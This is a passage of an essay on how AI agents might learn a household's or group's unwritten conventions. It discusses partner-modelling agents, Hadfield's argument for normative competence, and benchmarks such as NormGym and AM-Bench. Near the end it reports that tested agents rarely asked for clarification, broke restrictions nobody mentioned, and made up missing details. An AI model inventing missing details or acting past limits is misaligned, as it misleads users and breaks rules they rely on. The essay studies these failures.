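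More counting can't correct this mistake, because bakers use the oven exactly as often as the robot expects. The robot could reserve some probability for a meaning it hasn't thought of, but that probability would slowly shrink as its predictions kept matching what it saw. To discover its error from watching, it would have to look at what is on the trays. A more intelligent robot would be more likely to look there, or to think of allergies in the first place, and wide reading helps with both.

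### Telling the task from the partner

A newcomer also has to work out which parts of what it sees are conventions. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) designed an agent that learns this by playing with many partners. In their simplest example, two players each pull one of four levers and score a point if they both pull the same good lever. In situation A only lever 1 is good, so the rules of the task lead every sensible partner to pull it. In situation B levers 2 and 4 are both good, so the choice between them is a convention, and it varies from partner to partner.

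The agent has one module for the task and a separate one for each partner. Both give a probability for every action, and the agent combines them as

π(*a* | *s*) = *g*ₜ(*a* | *s*) × *g*ₚ(*a* | *z*) / *Z*,

where *a* is an action, *s* is the situation, *z* is the information about *s* that the task module passes on, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training pushes the task module *g*ₜ towards the average of the best responses to all the partners. If partners split evenly in situation B, that is 50% for lever 2 and 50% for lever 4.

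Suppose after a few rounds with a new partner, the partner module *g*ₚ gives 70% to lever 4 and 10% to each of the others. The combined probabilities are then 87.5% for lever 4, 12.5% for lever 2, and zero for levers 1 and 3. The agent did not have to relearn that levers 1 and 3 are useless. With a new partner, it keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module, and with an old partner on a new task, it does the reverse. Shih and colleagues report that this let their agents adapt quickly in the lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi.

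Their model assumes that an agent can't use a partner's choice in one situation to predict the partner's choices in others. But human conventions are often linked, which makes them easier for a newcomer to learn. For example, a household that takes its shoes off at the door probably also keeps outdoor clothes off the beds. An agent that had learned such links from text could sometimes infer several conventions from one observation.

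### Hadfield's case against stored norms

In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that the ability to learn norms matters more than any stored set of them. She told her audience that any of them could work out the norms of any human community in history by observing how people behaved. She thinks AI systems need this general ability, because storing the norms themselves would require a rule for every group and context. She gives the example of a graphic designer asked to draw German soldiers in 1943. The designer would either know what the client wanted or ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, the creator of the musical *Hamilton*.

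Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop the argument in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define "normative competence" as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust accordingly. These sanctions include mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as legal penalties.

They give two main reasons why developers can't just give an agent the norms in advance. First, instructions are always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet. People fill the gaps with shared norms and laws, but those have gaps too. Second, norms change, and some that people still profess are no longer enforced, so an agent has to look at what people currently punish. Suppose an agent buys goods for a retailer and finds many people on social media accusing a supplier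 of not paying its taxes. To judge whether buying from that supplier is still acceptable, the agent has to predict how others will react.

This is a strong argument against relying on a list, but a weaker one against the pretraining claim, because the ability to learn norms might itself come from reading about people who learned them. Hadfield calls it an open question whether models need special machinery for attending to punishment. Her remark about her audience also leaves out how long they would take to learn the norms, and Bicchieri's experience abroad suggests it could be a long time. A pure convention may also have no sanction attached. If two people collide in a corridor and both apologise, the collision is the only sign that somebody went the wrong way.

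### When silence is the only clue

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), Hadfield and her colleagues later tested whether language models have this ability. They listed 48 rules for writing messages. Most were too odd to have appeared in training data as social norms, such as writing "drendal" instead of "and", starting with "gramblix" or including a musical note. A newcomer agent answered 50 difficult multiple-choice questions in the company of two agents that knew the rule. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. Otherwise, they replied "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the test went on.

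The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, did not learn the rules even with a memory of its last ten discussions, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed to follow the rules in the same set-up. But the instructions never mentioned a hidden rule. They only told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. The models may therefore have failed partly because they weren't looking for a rule.

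Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that rewrote the newcomer's message before the others saw it. In the simplest of four designs, they showed this model some transcripts and told it to make the message match them. Its messages followed the rule 61% of the time on average. In another design, the model first put the rule into words and then applied it. This succeeded 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. In the other two designs, the model either compared accepted messages with refused ones or estimated what each of the other agents believed. Across all four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% and the other two models about 35%.

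These modules did the learning for the newcomer, and some ran on a much stronger model. The results therefore reflect that model's abilities more than those of Gemma 3 4B. They also suggest that a more capable learner would do considerably better.

Success depended heavily on the type of rule. Modules added a required symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, replaced a word with an invented one 30% of the time, and used a word an exact number of times 17% of the time. Some of these failures are probably poor execution, since a model can have learned that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Others are hard to explain. With the simplest design, Qwen3 8B followed the rule about starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax".

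Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits unrelated to the rule, such as adding a star. The modules copied these too, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying everything can be sensible for a newcomer if it has no downside. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that space, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current systems mimic behaviour well but can't tell which behaviours a group enforces.

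### Learning from other people's mistakes

A test of stronger models gave somewhat better results. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, placed a newcomer on a grid laid out as a café, a shop or a similar place, with five to nine other agents. The 50 rules were arbitrary. One required agents to queue in a zigzag, and others reserved certain doors for agents with a particular shirt colour. Any agent that broke the rule got a red X that everyone could see. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the rule, then had to complete new errands without breaking it.

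Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of the trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having learned the rule. People scored 88.0%, but that score includes only the best performance on each rule, so a typical person may have done much worse.

The stronger models learned quickly for about 50 steps and then made little further progress, though they kept breaking rules. Their beliefs improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It then watched others make 173 such moves without penalty, and changed its mind only when it got a red X itself. Every breach in the game drew an X, so a better reasoner would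 have rejected the theory after a single unpunished move.

Li and colleagues also checked for the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues had found. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still followed six of the rules perfectly, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. This is evidence against a general inability to tell rules from habits. But the model had already mastered these rules, and a red X shows which act broke the rule far more clearly than "No response." does.

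Training a small Qwen model on some rules only raised its score on rules it had not seen from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### Whether agents ask

An agent can learn in seconds by asking what it might take weeks to learn by watching. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats a question as a Bayesian update and measures its usefulness by how far the exchange shifts the agent's probabilities towards what the user wants. Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. The agent should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the agent's probability that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from asking.

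Suppose a mistake with the oven wastes an hour and a question takes one minute of a baker's time. After watching two bakers, the first robot has an 18% chance of being wrong. Its expected loss from not asking is about 11 minutes, so it should ask. The second robot, after watching 200 bakers, estimates its chance of being wrong at 0.03%. Its expected loss is about one second, so it puts the almond biscuits in without asking.

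Current agents often fail to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting up access permissions for a folder. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. The models worked through four harnesses, the software that manages what a model sees and which tools it can use. Over 20,160 runs, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth.

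With complete instructions, agents finished the task within the restrictions 76.5% of the time. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished about as many tasks but kept to the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both finished the task and kept to them. An agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a restriction that nobody mentioned, but it could have asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that if somebody had answered the agents' questions, success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the instructions lacked the goal, but by only 3 when they lacked the restrictions.

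So agents ask more usefully when they can't see what to do than when they could carry on but would break a rule. That is worrying for conventions, because a newcomer who doesn't know a convention can usually carry on without it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises similar findings from earlier tests, in which ten models asked too little, especially late in a conversation, and agents made up missing details. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling models to ask isn't enough, because their models then either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. A seven-billion-weight model did better after training that rewarded it for asking at the right time and for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. Models therefore seem able to learn to ask well, at least when the questions are about facts.

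### What the learning costs

An agent that learns conventions mainly by breaking them has to break each one at least once. If copies of it moved into a million homes with ten private conventions each, they would make at least ten million mistakes. A more intelligent agent could avoid many of these by watching the household first, which current models do badly. Its copies could also share what they learned, but that would help little with a rule that only one family follows.

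An agent can learn a convention by watching only if a situation that calls for it arises. An agent living with a family may wait years to see how they behave after a death, and a mistake would hurt most at that time. Greater intelligence can't make the occasion come sooner. The agent could ask in advance, but few people want to discuss their future mourning with a machine that is new to their home.

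Trial and error is no use when a first mistake can't be undone, such as repeating a secret or touching a sterile instrument. But an agent can often see the danger without knowing the convention, as with Kate's pill bottle, and leave things as they are. General knowledge from text can greatly reduce the harm from such mistakes, though the agent will work more slowly because it stops to check.

People who hide their disapproval slow every other kind of learning. In *NormGym* every breach drew a red X. Suppose instead that 40% of breaches draw a reaction, roughly what people expected of strangers in the study by Rai and colleagues. An agent that suspects a rule would have to see people break it nine times in a row without a reaction before the odds shifted against the rule by a factor of about 100. A sharper observer might need fewer cases because it notices a stiff smile or a slight pause,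 but sharper observation doesn't help if people show nothing at all.

Questions can be unwelcome too. If an agent asks a couple at a party what "Is it late?" means, the host learns that they want to leave. A committee may rely on silence because it spares members from saying yes or no aloud. A more intelligent agent could choose a better moment, ask the right person and ask fewer questions, but only down to a limit. In the town with twenty conventions, where general knowledge left about 9.4 bits of uncertainty, the agent would need at least 9.4 yes-or-no questions on average, even if it chose them perfectly. A talkative neighbour could supply the same information in a few sentences, but people can't always put their conventions into words.

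Not knowing a convention is most dangerous when the agent doesn't notice the gap, because it then has no reason to watch or ask. Greater intelligence and wider reading about types of convention should make such unnoticed gaps much rarer. The students and GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' study at least saw after each round whether they had understood each other, but a newcomer to a bakery may not learn of a misunderstanding until a customer falls ill.

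Even an agent that thinks of every possibility may lack the evidence to choose between them. Suppose the robot realises that the red cloth could mean "no nuts" or "no gluten", but every tray it has seen go into that oven contained neither. As in the underpass, the evidence favours neither answer. The robot can at least recognise this and ask before it puts in a tray of ordinary bread.
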